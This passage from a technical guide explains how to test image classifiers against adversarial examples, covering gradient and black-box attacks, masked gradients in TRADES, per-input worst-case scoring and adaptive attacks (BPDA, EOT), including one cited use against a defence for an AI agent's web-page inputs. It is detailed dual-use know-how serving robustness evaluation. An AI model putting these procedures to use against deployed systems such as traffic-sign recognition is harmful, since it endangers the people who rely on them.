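$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{f_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x)}{f_{\pi_1}(x) - f_{\pi_3}(x)},$$

where $f_{\pi_1}$ and $f_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the panda photograph has a third logit of 1.1, its DLR is −0.3/3 = −0.1, and it stays −0.1 whatever positive number multiplies the logits. The formula needs at least three classes, so a detector that only separates "defective" from "sound" needs another loss. A targeted version, which aims at one chosen wrong class, needs at least four.

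Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD and six versions of PGD, with equal budgets, on 43 defended models. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy and on 35 with DLR. The average gains were modest. With DLR, average robust accuracy was 48.5% under Auto-PGD and 50.5% under the strongest single version of PGD. The main benefit is that the tester no longer has to guess a step size, a choice that made a difference of ten percentage points in the table above. Most of the models on which plain PGD won had masked gradients, and the extreme fixed step of $2\varepsilon$ worked best on those models.

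Auto-PGD is still among the strongest gradient-based attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each with at most 2,000 queries per input. It scored each attack by how close its robustness curve came to the best result of all the attacks combined, with 100% for a perfect match. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD and its targeted version both scored above 97%, while FGSM scored 63%.

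Each step of PGD or Auto-PGD requires one forward and one backward pass, so 100 steps take 200 queries. Each run tests only one perturbation budget, so a robustness curve with ten points takes ten runs, though the tester can skip any input on which the model has already failed at a smaller budget.

### DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, FAB and FMN

One run of a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each input, and the distances together give the whole robustness curve. DeepFool was an early and very fast method of this kind. It treats the network as linear around the current point $x_i$ and steps to the boundary of that linear approximation. For two classes the step is

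$$r_i = -\frac{g(x_i)}{\|\nabla g(x_i)\|_2^2}\, \nabla g(x_i).$$

In the example, the first step is −(2/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.24, −0.32). Its length is 0.4, which is the exact distance to the boundary. DeepFool then lengthens the total change by 2% to cross the boundary, giving a final length of 0.408. On a network, the first step usually lands near the boundary, so DeepFool recomputes the gradient and repeats until the predicted class changes.

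With more classes, it estimates the distance to each rival class and moves toward the closest, which may not be the class with the second-largest logit. A rival whose logit trails by 0.3 is an estimated 0.6 away if the gradient of the gap has length 0.5, while a rival that trails by 1.0 is 0.2 away if that gradient has length 5.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool's changes were on average a fifth the size of FGSM's. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per image and FGSM took 0.08. The size comparison favours DeepFool somewhat, because it used ℓ2 length, which FGSM is not designed to minimise, and because FGSM had to use a single $\varepsilon$ large enough to fool 90% of the images.

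DeepFool's weakness is that it stops at the first error it finds. Each step starts from the current point, and nothing pulls the search back towards the original image, so the path can drift. The DeepFool paper says the method may miss the smallest change. With the Foolbox library's code, it scored only 41% to 47% in AttackBench on CIFAR-10. DeepFool takes little compute, so it is still useful for getting rough distances for a large number of inputs, but those distances should not go in a safety report.

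The Carlini-Wagner attack comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), by Carlini and Wagner. It turns the search into a trade-off between a small change and a wrong answer. In its untargeted ℓ2 form it minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(g(x'),\, 0\big).$$

The second term is a penalty that becomes zero once the model is wrong. The attack sets $x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(z) + 1)$ and searches over $z$, which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping.

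The attack's success depends on the constant $c$. In the linear example, the attack minimizes $r^2 + c\,(2 - 5r)$ for a change of length $r$ in the best direction, up to the boundary. With $c = 0.1$, the minimum is at $r = 0.25$, where the gap is still 0.75, so the attack fails. With $c$ at 0.16 or above, the minimum is on the boundary, at $r = 0.4$. On a network, too large a $c$ also makes the attack worse, because the first steps then move towards any error, regardless of the size of the change. The attack therefore uses binary search to find the smallest $c$ for which it succeeds.

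This takes a lot of computation. When Carlini and Wagner compared seven possible penalty terms, they used 20 values of $c$ and 10,000 gradient steps for each, which is about 400,000 queries per image. The best penalties used the logit gap or something close to it, and the worst was cross-entropy, which earlier attacks had favoured. The worst penalty found changes three times as large as the best did.

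The logit gap is the part of the method still in standard use, as an attack loss. The penalty approach is still a good template for writing a new attack on an unusual model. For example, *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) adapts it to networks with a "tropical" layer, which had resisted the standard version. The method's performance as an off-the-shelf ℓ2 attack depends heavily on the implementation. On AttackBench's undefended CIFAR-10 network, five libraries' versions scored between 65% and 96%.

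Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) starts from DeepFool's idea and corrects the drift. At each step it linearises the network around the current point $x^{(i)}$ and finds the nearest rival's boundary. It then computes two moves: $\delta^{(i)}$, which takes the current point to that boundary, and $\delta_{\text{orig}}$, which takes the original input $x$ there. The next point is a mixture of the two:

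$$x^{(i+1)} = (1 - a)\big(x^{(i)} + \eta\, \delta^{(i)}\big) + a\big(x + \eta\, \delta_{\text{orig}}\big).$$

The weight $a$ pulls the search towards the part of the boundary nearest the original image. It grows with the current point's distance from the boundary, up to a cap of 0.1 on small images. The factor $\eta$, slightly above 1, carries the point across the boundary. Whenever the model is wrong at the new point, FAB moves 10% of the way back towards the original and continues from there, which lets it move along the boundary and find errors closer to the original. A final search on the line between the closest error found and the original shortens the change to the image where possible. In the linear example with $\eta = 1.05$, the first step has length 0.42, and the final search cuts it to exactly 0.4.

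Each iteration of FAB takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The basic version also needs a gradient for every class, which becomes slow with hundreds of classes, so a targeted version handles one rival class at a time. FAB has no step size to tune, and rescaling the logits does not affect it. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, covering five budgets with 100 restarts took about 12,100 seconds with FAB and 31,900 with PGD. The two attacks were close in strength under ℓ∞. FAB was clearly better under ℓ1 and ℓ2 on small images, and PGD was slightly better under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 on a subset of ImageNet.

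FAB, which Croce and Hein describe as resistant to gradient masking, does resist masking caused by large logits, as the 0.3% result shows, but not every kind. One AttackBench model used a defence called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Under ℓ∞, Auto-PGD scored up to 95.8% against it, while FAB and DeepFool scored about 1%. FAB and DeepFool did find errors for most inputs, but at very large distances, probably because tiny changes to the input switch units on and off in such a network, so a linear approximation is wrong almost as soon as the search moves. A tester who used only FAB would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness.

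The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) by Pintor and colleagues is more recent and combines PGD's steps with a budget that moves. Every iteration makes two updates:

1. **Adjust the budget.** Until the search finds an error, FMN sets $\varepsilon = \|\delta\|_p + g(x + \delta)/\|\nabla g(x + \delta)\|_q$, which is the distance formula from the linear example. After the first error, it shrinks $\varepsilon$ by a small fraction whenever the model is wrong at the current point and raises it by a small fraction whenever the model is right.
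2. **Move the change.** FMN takes a gradient step that lowers the logit gap, then projects the result back inside the new budget.

The fractions and the gradient steps both shrink during the run, so the search moves back and forth across the boundary in smaller and smaller steps. In the linear example under ℓ∞, the first update gives 2/7. A gradient step of length 1 then gives (−0.6, −0.8), and the projection clips both values to −0.286, which gives the nearest point on the boundary.

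FMN runs one forward and one backward pass per step and works under ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It needs neither the per-image penalty constant that Carlini-Wagner uses nor the misclassified starting point that some boundary-following attacks require. It ranked in AttackBench's top five on CIFAR-10 under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2. *HO-FMN* (2024) keeps FMN's two updates and adds an automatic search for good settings.

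Like the others, FMN can return an error that is not the nearest one, and it sometimes finds none. Against an AttackBench model trained for certified robustness, it found no error under ℓ∞ for 2.7% of inputs, even with no limit on the size of the change. An unlimited change could turn the input into a picture of a different object, so errors existed for those inputs and FMN missed them. Testers should count such inputs separately and attack them again with another method, because recording them as infinitely robust would inflate the curve.

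Fixed-budget attacks can also measure minimum distances if the tester repeats them at different perturbation budgets. Cinà and colleagues started each attack at a small budget, doubled it after every failure and halved it after every success, then narrowed the range by binary search. With ten rounds inside the same limit of 2,000 queries, Auto-PGD matched or beat most of the attacks designed to find minimum distances. A team that already has a good fixed-budget attack can therefore get a robustness curve without adopting a second tool, although each round gets only a tenth of the queries.

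### Searching without gradients

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) needs only the model's scores. It starts with a change that already uses the full budget, then repeatedly proposes a new change in a random square of the image and keeps it if the logit gap falls. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so early proposals alter large areas and later ones make fine corrections (*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, 2022).

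The linear example has only two values, so a "square" is a single value. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and a starting change of (0.3, −0.3), the gap is 2 + 0.9 − 1.2 = 1.7. If the first proposal flips the first value of the change to −0.3, the gap drops to −0.1 and the attack succeeds without computing a gradient.

Square Attack never uses gradients, so gradient masking cannot mislead it. This makes it useful even to a tester who has the model's weights. If it breaks an input that Auto-PGD could not, the gradients are probably unreliable. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that Square Attack sometimes beat white-box attacks on standard benchmarks, and that on ImageNet it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the previous best attack of its kind under ℓ∞. A typical run uses 5,000 forward passes. *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) describes it as a strong baseline for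 black-box tests. AttackBench does not rank Square Attack because the benchmark excludes attacks that don't use gradients.

Square Attack can still miss errors that exist. Its random proposals rarely find an error that requires changing thousands of pixels in a precise pattern. If the system rounds its scores to whole percentages, most proposals will appear to make no difference. If the model adds random noise to its input, some proposals will look better or worse by chance.

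The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, needs only the predicted class. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as a picture of something else, and moves towards the original. Each step proposes a small random move along the decision boundary and a small move towards the original. The attack keeps the new point if the model is still wrong there and otherwise tries again. It returns the remaining distance between the final image and the original.

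The walk is slow because each answer carries little information. It may take hundreds of thousands of updates, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019). If the walk stops early, the measured distance will be larger than the true one, and a bad starting image can lead to the wrong part of the boundary. The attack is realistic against an online service that returns a label for every upload, but not for an outsider attacking the traffic-sign car. If an attacker needed one minute to alter a sign and watch a car react, 100,000 attempts would take 69 days of continuous work.

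An attacker in that position would more likely use transfer. They train or download a substitute model for the same task, run a white-box attack on it, and try the resulting inputs on the target. This works because different models often make the same mistakes. Transfer needs no queries to the target before the final attempt, but it needs a substitute that resembles the target, and the attacker can rarely tell in advance how close the resemblance is.

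Transfer attacks usually understate what an attacker who knows more about the model could do. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 64% accurate on transferred examples but only 46% accurate under white-box attacks. On handwritten digits, the figures were 95% and 89%. Testing the CIFAR-10 network by transfer alone would have overstated its white-box robustness by at least 18 percentage points.

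If transferred examples fool a model more often than a white-box attack does, something is wrong with the white-box attack, because anyone with the weights could also have used the transferred examples. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained digit network showed a small gap of this kind. It misclassified 19.6% of the examples made for the undefended network, but 17.9% of those FGSM made using its own gradients.

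### Which method answers which question

The costs below are for one input at typical settings, and a difficult model may need many more queries.

| Question | Method | Access needed | Typical cost | Usual way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the test code work? | FGSM | Weights | 3 queries | Jumps over errors on curved models |
| Does the model withstand the budget from the threat table? | Auto-PGD, with both losses | Weights | 200 queries per loss for 100 steps | Masked gradients |
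| Can an attacker make a 30 limit read as 80? | Targeted Auto-PGD | Weights | 200 queries per target class | Masked gradients |
| Roughly how far from the boundary are a million inputs? | DeepFool | Weights | Dozens to hundreds of queries | Stops at the first error, often too far away |
| How does robust accuracy fall as the budget grows? | FMN, or Auto-PGD repeated at several budgets | Weights | 2,000 queries | Settles on a distant error or finds none |
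| Is there a closer error than FMN found? | FAB | Weights | 300 queries for 100 iterations, more with many classes | Linear approximation breaks down |
| How can a tester attack an unusual architecture or a custom loss? | Carlini-Wagner | Weights | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of queries | Badly chosen penalty constant |
| Are the gradients hiding errors? | Square Attack | Scores | 5,000 queries | Coarse or noisy scores, or too few queries |
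| What could someone do who sees only the predicted class? | Boundary Attack | Predicted class | Often over 100,000 queries | Stops while still far from the nearest error |
| What could someone do without querying the system? | Transfer | A substitute model | 1 query to the target, plus the attack on the substitute | Substitute differs too much from the target |

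## Why no single attack is enough

High robust accuracy against one attack can mislead in four ways. The search may stop before it reaches an error. The model's gradients may lead the search away from the error. The error may lie outside the set of perturbations searched, or just beyond the one perturbation size (ε) tested. In the first two cases, the reported robust accuracy is too high. In the other two, it may be correct for the perturbations tested, but the tester needed to cover a wider range.

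### A search that stops too early

The number of steps an attack needs varies greatly between models. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained image networks using PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. They ran the attack with 10 steps and then with 200, using five restarts at each of two step sizes. Among the images each network had originally classified correctly, they measured the share for which the true class still scored higher than the original runner-up. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, this share was 60.1% after 10 steps and 8.4% after 200. The longer attack lowered it by only 2.0 percentage points for another transformer, DINO ViT-S/16, but by at least 20 points for 17 of the 42 networks.

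The short attack's score gave no hint of which networks would collapse. Its rank correlation with the later loss was −0.006, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. A better warning was how much PGD had gained over a single gradient step, which Huang and colleagues call drift:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{(\text{fall in the logit gap under PGD}) - (\text{fall under one step})}{\varepsilon \, \|\nabla g(x)\|_q}.$$

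The denominator is the largest fall that a linear approximation predicts. On a linear model, one full-budget step reaches the worst change, so the drift is zero. Across the 42 networks, the median drift after only 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the later loss.

Ranking networks by drift is useful when a team doesn't have the compute to run the long attack on every candidate. The 200-step runs took 41 GPU-hours, and the 10-step runs took about two. A team that could run only 11 long tests would have caught 11 of the 17 fragile networks by picking those with the highest drift, but only five by picking on the short attack's score.

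For a single model, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of attack steps and checking whether the model fails on more inputs. They also note that few realistic attackers could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. Extra steps help, though, only if the gradients guide the attack toward inputs the model gets wrong.

### Masked gradients in TRADES

TRADES is a popular form of adversarial training. It minimises

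$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x),\, p(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $p$ stands for the model's class probabilities and KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The first term rewards correct answers on unmodified images. The second penalises any change in the output when an attack alters the image, and β sets its weight.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with β = 3 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Two runs differed only in the random seed. They tested both with 10-step PGD (PGD-10) and with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks.

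| Attack | Accuracy, regular run | Accuracy, unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD-10 | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| Auto-PGD with DLR | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| FAB | 21.7% | 19.2% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack (the last four combined) | 20.3% | 10.4% |

Anyone choosing between the runs by PGD-10 would have picked the unstable one, which also did better on unmodified images but is about half as robust as the other. The three stronger gradient-based attacks would have revealed the problem, but their results were all around 19%, within half a point of one another. A tester could easily have taken that agreement as a sign that 19% was close to the truth. Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores, lowered the figure to 12.2%.

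Li and colleagues suspected gradient masking because Square Attack did better without using gradients. They also found that the loss around the test images was smooth for the regular run and jagged for the unstable one, which was further evidence of masking. They then used the gradient at the point where PGD stopped to estimate how much more the loss could rise within the budget. In the linear example with ε = 0.3, the logit gap could still fall by 1.4 after PGD's first step and by nothing after its last. In the unstable run, the estimated remaining rise in loss jumped partway through training, and in the same epoch PGD's successive steps began to point in conflicting directions. PGD-10 accuracy barely moved, so a team monitoring only that figure would have missed the change.

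The likely cause is the second term of the TRADES objective. The training attack searches for changes to the image that move the model's output away from its output on the clean image, regardless of the true label, and the model can learn to make that search fail. In some epochs, the unstable model classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. When Li and colleagues replaced the training attack with ordinary PGD aimed at the label, the average difference between PGD-10 and AutoAttack fell from 14.7 points to 4.2, about the same as in regular runs. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 54.2% to 50.3%.

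The problem was not rare. Li and colleagues trained ten models at each setting and counted a run as unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy exceeded its Square Attack accuracy by at least 8 points. With a learning rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-100, the counts were:

| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
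| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The two runs compared above used β = 3 and a batch size of 256, a setting at which the "regular" run was the less common outcome. A lower learning rate sometimes helped. With β = 3 and a batch size of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a rate of 0.05 and none at 0.01. The dataset also mattered. Across the three values of β at batch size 256, one of 18 runs was unstable on CIFAR-10, compared with five of nine on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A team that tried the method only on CIFAR-10 would probably have missed the instability.

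The random seed alone can determine the outcome, so a good result for one model does not guarantee a good result for another trained the same way. Testers need to rerun the full set of attacks after every retraining, including the attack that does not use gradients.

### Take the worst result for each input, then average

AutoAttack's 10.4% is lower than the result of any of its four members because different attacks break different images. An attack battery should be scored in the same way, which five images are enough to show:

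| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | 60% |
| FAB | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | 60% |
| Square Attack | right | right | right | wrong | right | 80% |
| Worst result per image | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 20% |

The average over the three attacks is 67%, and the best single attack leaves 60%. But an attacker who can run all three will fool the model on four images out of five. Let $s_a(x)$ be 1 if the model is still right on input $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. For a battery of $|A|$ attacks,

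$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x} \min_{a} s_a(x) \;\le\; \min_{a} \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x} s_a(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a} \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x} s_a(x).$$

All three quantities are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, and the first is the tightest. For the unstable TRADES run, they are 10.4%, 12.2% and 17.4%.

Averaging accuracy over attacks also makes a model look more robust when a weak attack is added. If a fifth attack had fooled the unstable model on no new images, leaving its accuracy at 55.9%, the average would have risen from 17.4% to 25.1%, while the per-input score would have stayed at 10.4%.

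Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-input score, though they note that the strongest single attack often gives a very close result. In the two TRADES runs, the differences were 1.0 and 1.7 points. Published averages don't show which inputs each attack succeeded on, so nobody can calculate the per-input score from them. Testers should therefore save the outcome for every input under every attack.

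The same rule applies across perturbation sets, where researchers call the result union accuracy. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports a CIFAR-100 model that kept 28.4% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks but only 18.2% when it had to classify each image correctly under all three of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

### The wrong perturbation set, or the wrong budget

A thorough search of one perturbation set gives little information about the others. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), then the largest test across multiple attack types, evaluated 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Three types limited the change to an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball, two moved pixels, two altered the image's JPEG coefficients, one shifted colours, and one limited the change by a learned measure of how different two images look.

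Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues divided each model's accuracy under an attack by that of a small network trained against that attack, and multiplied by 100. The best average score was 67.8, but no model scored above 3.3 on its worst attack. Since the small network's accuracy can't exceed 100%, every model got at most 3.3% of the images right under its worst attack, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

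The result is partly due to the strengths chosen. The ℓ∞ attacks went up to about 0.1, three times the usual 8/255, and some model is bound to do badly on one of 180 attacks. The scores for the attacks that move pixels are more informative because they average over all strengths. The highest score was 38.5 on elastic warps and 50.4 on the other pixel-moving attack. None of the three models with the highest overall averages was the best on either. A loose camera bracket also moves pixels, though far more uniformly, so a high overall average would be poor evidence about the loose-bracket row of the traffic-sign car's threat table.

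Dai and colleagues object to union accuracy because one very hard attack can lower every model's score. This is a fair objection for a leaderboard, which is meant to show differences between models. It has less force for a release decision, because a low score is correct if the deployment exposes the system to that attack.

Even among the standard norms, the differences are large. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 models and ranked them under each norm by the area under the whole robustness curve. The table gives robust accuracy at the usual reference budgets for the three top-ranked models and for a model trained on all three norms.

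| Model | Trained against | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ1, ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First under ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | 66.7% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| First under ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| First under ℓ1 | ℓ1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| Trained on all three | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% |

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every colour value change by up to about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets the attacker move 12 of the image's 3,072 values, or four whole pixels, from one end of that scale to the other. The ℓ∞ winner was not trained on changes that large, and its accuracy is at most 7.8% against an attacker who can use any of the three norms. A team that cared equally about all three would do better with the ℓ2 winner, whose lowest accuracy across the three norms is 43.6%.

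Testing each set of allowed changes separately can still miss attacks that combine them. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) combines a small rotation and shift with a small ℓ∞ change, scaling both down to keep the total within the attacker's limit. Models trained to withstand either one at full strength were weaker against the combination. A vandalised sign seen in fog similarly combines two kinds of change.

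Testing at a single ε can be just as misleading as testing with a single norm. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found that a model trained against ℓ2 attacks also seemed to resist elastic warps, until they made the warps larger. The ranking of models can also change with ε. Under ℓ2 at ε = 0.5, one of the ℓ∞-trained models in Scionis and colleagues' study leads the model trained on all three norms by 11 points, but it falls behind at larger values of ε.

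### Can ℓ∞ results stand in for the rest?

Many teams test only under ℓ∞, where the attacks are best developed, and hope that a model robust to those attacks will also resist others. Some evidence supports this. Kang and colleagues trained models on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and scored them relative to models trained against each attack. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 raised the ℓ∞ score from 7.3 to 72.1 and the average score on six other attacks, including elastic warps and simulated fog and snow, from 14.0 to 42.3.

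Beyond that point, the two scores moved in opposite directions. Training at 32/255 raised the ℓ∞ score to 88.1 but lowered the average on the other six attacks to 31.8. The ℓ∞ score separated defended models from undefended ones, but among defended models, a higher score could come with worse results on the other attacks.

The rankings by Scionis and colleagues give a rank correlation of 0.85 between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 on ImageNet, where all ten models had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-10, the correlation across 20 models is about zero. Three of those models come last under both norms. Without them the correlation is −0.65, so the remaining 17 models tend to rank lower under ℓ1 the higher they rank under ℓ∞.

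The variety of training norms on CIFAR-10 explains much but not all of the difference. Among the 12 CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞, the correlation is still only 0.31. Eleven of these have similar ℓ1 scores, so their order depends on small differences. The ImageNet models split into five strong and five weak models under ℓ1, and the ℓ∞ ranking gives the same split except for one swapped pair.

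An ℓ∞ test can therefore expose an undefended model, and it may sort models whose robustness differs widely. It can't reliably separate close competitors or predict a model's accuracy under another kind of change. One of the ImageNet models kept 29.7% accuracy under ℓ∞ at 4/255 but only 1.9% under ℓ1 at its reference budget of 40. A strict ℓ∞ filter could also reject the model a team needs. A team worried about a few badly corrupted pixels would want the model that did best under ℓ1 in the table above, which keeps only 35.7% accuracy under ℓ∞.

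### When more attacks add nothing

Running near copies of the same attack is rarely worthwhile. Carlini and colleagues give the example of the Basic Iterative Method, which is almost the same as PGD without the random start. Running both is less useful than running either one alongside an attack that searches differently.

Giving the same attacks more queries can also stop revealing new errors. Scionis and colleagues attacked each model with ensembles limited to 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per input. For the ℓ∞ winner, robust accuracy under ℓ∞ was 66.7% at all three limits, while under ℓ1 it fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. Testers therefore have to check for a plateau under each norm separately. A plateau shows only that one family of attacks has stopped finding new errors. These ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks, and the TRADES study shows how several such attacks can produce similar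 estimates of robust accuracy that are all far too high.

Some attacks are redundant with other tests. In the 2019 experiments on combined attacks, mixtures of two ℓp changes were no stronger than the two attacks run separately, although mixtures with rotation were. Attacks outside the threat model, such as fog on a digital X-ray, can lower a model's score without measuring its reliability in deployment.

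An attack that finds no new errors may still be worth running as a check on the others. In the regular TRADES run, Square Attack left more images correctly classified (24.3%) than Auto-PGD with DLR did (21.3%), as expected. Square Attack lowered the combined score by at most one point, but Li and colleagues relied on its results to tell regular runs from unstable ones.

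## Adapting attacks to the defence under test

Researchers tuned the attacks in a standard battery on the defences that existed at the time. A new defence may include something those attacks were not tuned for, such as random noise or a step with no usable gradient, and every attack in the battery can then fail. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider results against non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. The designer of an adaptive attack assumes that the attacker knows everything about the defence except the random numbers it will draw. The designer then finds what is blocking the search for adversarial examples and changes the attack to get around it.

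Cryptographers make the same assumption when they publish an algorithm and keep only the key secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret in a defence only if the defence's owner can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out from queries. Fresh noise drawn for every input is acceptable, but a fixed filter in front of the traffic-sign classifier is not, because anyone who copies the car's software gets the filter too.

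### From obfuscated gradients to thirteen broken defences

Much of the method comes from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the defence's design. It takes three forms:

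- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a step such as rounding or is numerically unstable.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next, because the defence randomises the input or the network.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when the defence feeds its output back into itself many times, which makes it behave like an extremely deep network.

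Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defences that obfuscated their gradients, and partly broke the seventh. The other two defences used adversarial training and did not obfuscate their gradients.

Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a checklist in 2019 and warned against following it mechanically. By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included an adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues checked whether those attacks were adequate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen. Because of how they chose the defences, this result is not a failure rate for the whole field. Still, most of these defences had already passed an adaptive test that their inventors had designed.

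The successful attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

### The procedure

1. **Read the defence.** List every operation between the raw input and the final prediction, and mark those that are random, repeated or not differentiable. The code is a better guide than the paper, which may describe it imperfectly.
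2. **Find the component that blocks the search.** Switch components off one at a time and attack what remains. If the defence is random, start by fixing the random numbers. An attack that fails even then probably has a bug.
3. **Replace or average that component.** The choice depends on whether the component blocks gradients or makes them noisy.
4. **Attack.** Start with plain gradient descent and add complications only when it fails. The loss has to be consistent, so that a higher value always means a stronger attack. Suppose a defence also rejects suspicious inputs. A loss that adds the classifier's error to the detector's leniency can keep rising while the detector still catches every input.
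5. **Verify on the real system.** Run every altered input through the complete, unmodified defence, with fresh random numbers, and measure its distance from the original input.

The tester can use crude approximations in the earlier steps, because the last step counts only errors made by the real defence.

### Replacing a part that blocks gradients

Suppose a defence applies a preprocessing step $q$, such as rounding or JPEG compression, before the classifier $f$. Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real $q$ on the forward pass but substitutes a smooth function on the backward pass. If $q$ changes its input only slightly, the substitute can be the identity function, which gives

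$$\nabla_x f(q(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u = q(x)}.$$

The earlier two-value model has a logit gap of $3x_1 + 4x_2 + b$, which equals 2 at the input under test, and we assume this input's values are multiples of 0.1. If a defence rounds each value to the nearest 0.1, the rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, so PGD gets no direction and the model looks robust. With BPDA, the gradient is (3, 4) and the attack lowers both values. At $\varepsilon = 0.26$, each shift rounds to −0.3 and the gap falls to −0.1. Without the rounding, the same attack would have left a gap of 0.18, so the defence made the model easier to fool at this input.

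The substitution belongs only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function on both passes, the attack became much weaker or stopped working. BPDA also tends to need more steps, because each gradient is slightly wrong. Where $q$ changes the input a lot, the tester can train a small network to approximate $q$ and differentiate through that network. For defences that run an optimisation loop on the input, Athalye and colleagues search over a variable $z$ and set $x = h(z)$. They choose $h$ so that the loop leaves $h(z)$ unchanged, so the attack can skip the loop.

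### Averaging over randomness

If a defence draws random numbers $r$ for every input, the gradient from one run may mostly reflect that draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over $n$ draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L_r(x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L_{r_i}(x).$$

This is the same average used to find a sticker that works from many distances and angles, except that the randomness now comes from the defence instead of the road.

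Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel is 1 and the defence adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 4. A single draw has the wrong sign 40% of the time, so an attack that follows the sign makes little progress. Averaging 64 draws cuts the standard deviation to 0.5 and the share of wrong signs to about 2%. Each step then needs 64 times as many queries, so testers sometimes use too few draws.

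Both techniques remain in use. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applies them to images of web-shop pages that an AI agent reads. Against attackers who did not know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. Accuracy with compression fell to 8.3% when the attack used BPDA, and accuracy with added noise fell to 12.1% when the attack averaged over only two noise draws per step.

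### Transfer from a simplified copy

When a component of the defence is hard to approximate or average, the tester can build a copy of the defence without it, attack the copy, and try the resulting inputs on the original. The copy shares most or all of its weights with the original, so the two should make the same mistakes much more often than separately trained models do. Carlini and colleagues advise making the copy as similar to the original as possible and aiming for errors that the copy makes with high confidence, since these are more likely to carry over.

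### Signs that the gradients are misleading

Several results are impossible for a search that works properly, and testers can look for them before they know what is wrong:

| Observation | Why it points to a failed search |
|---|---|
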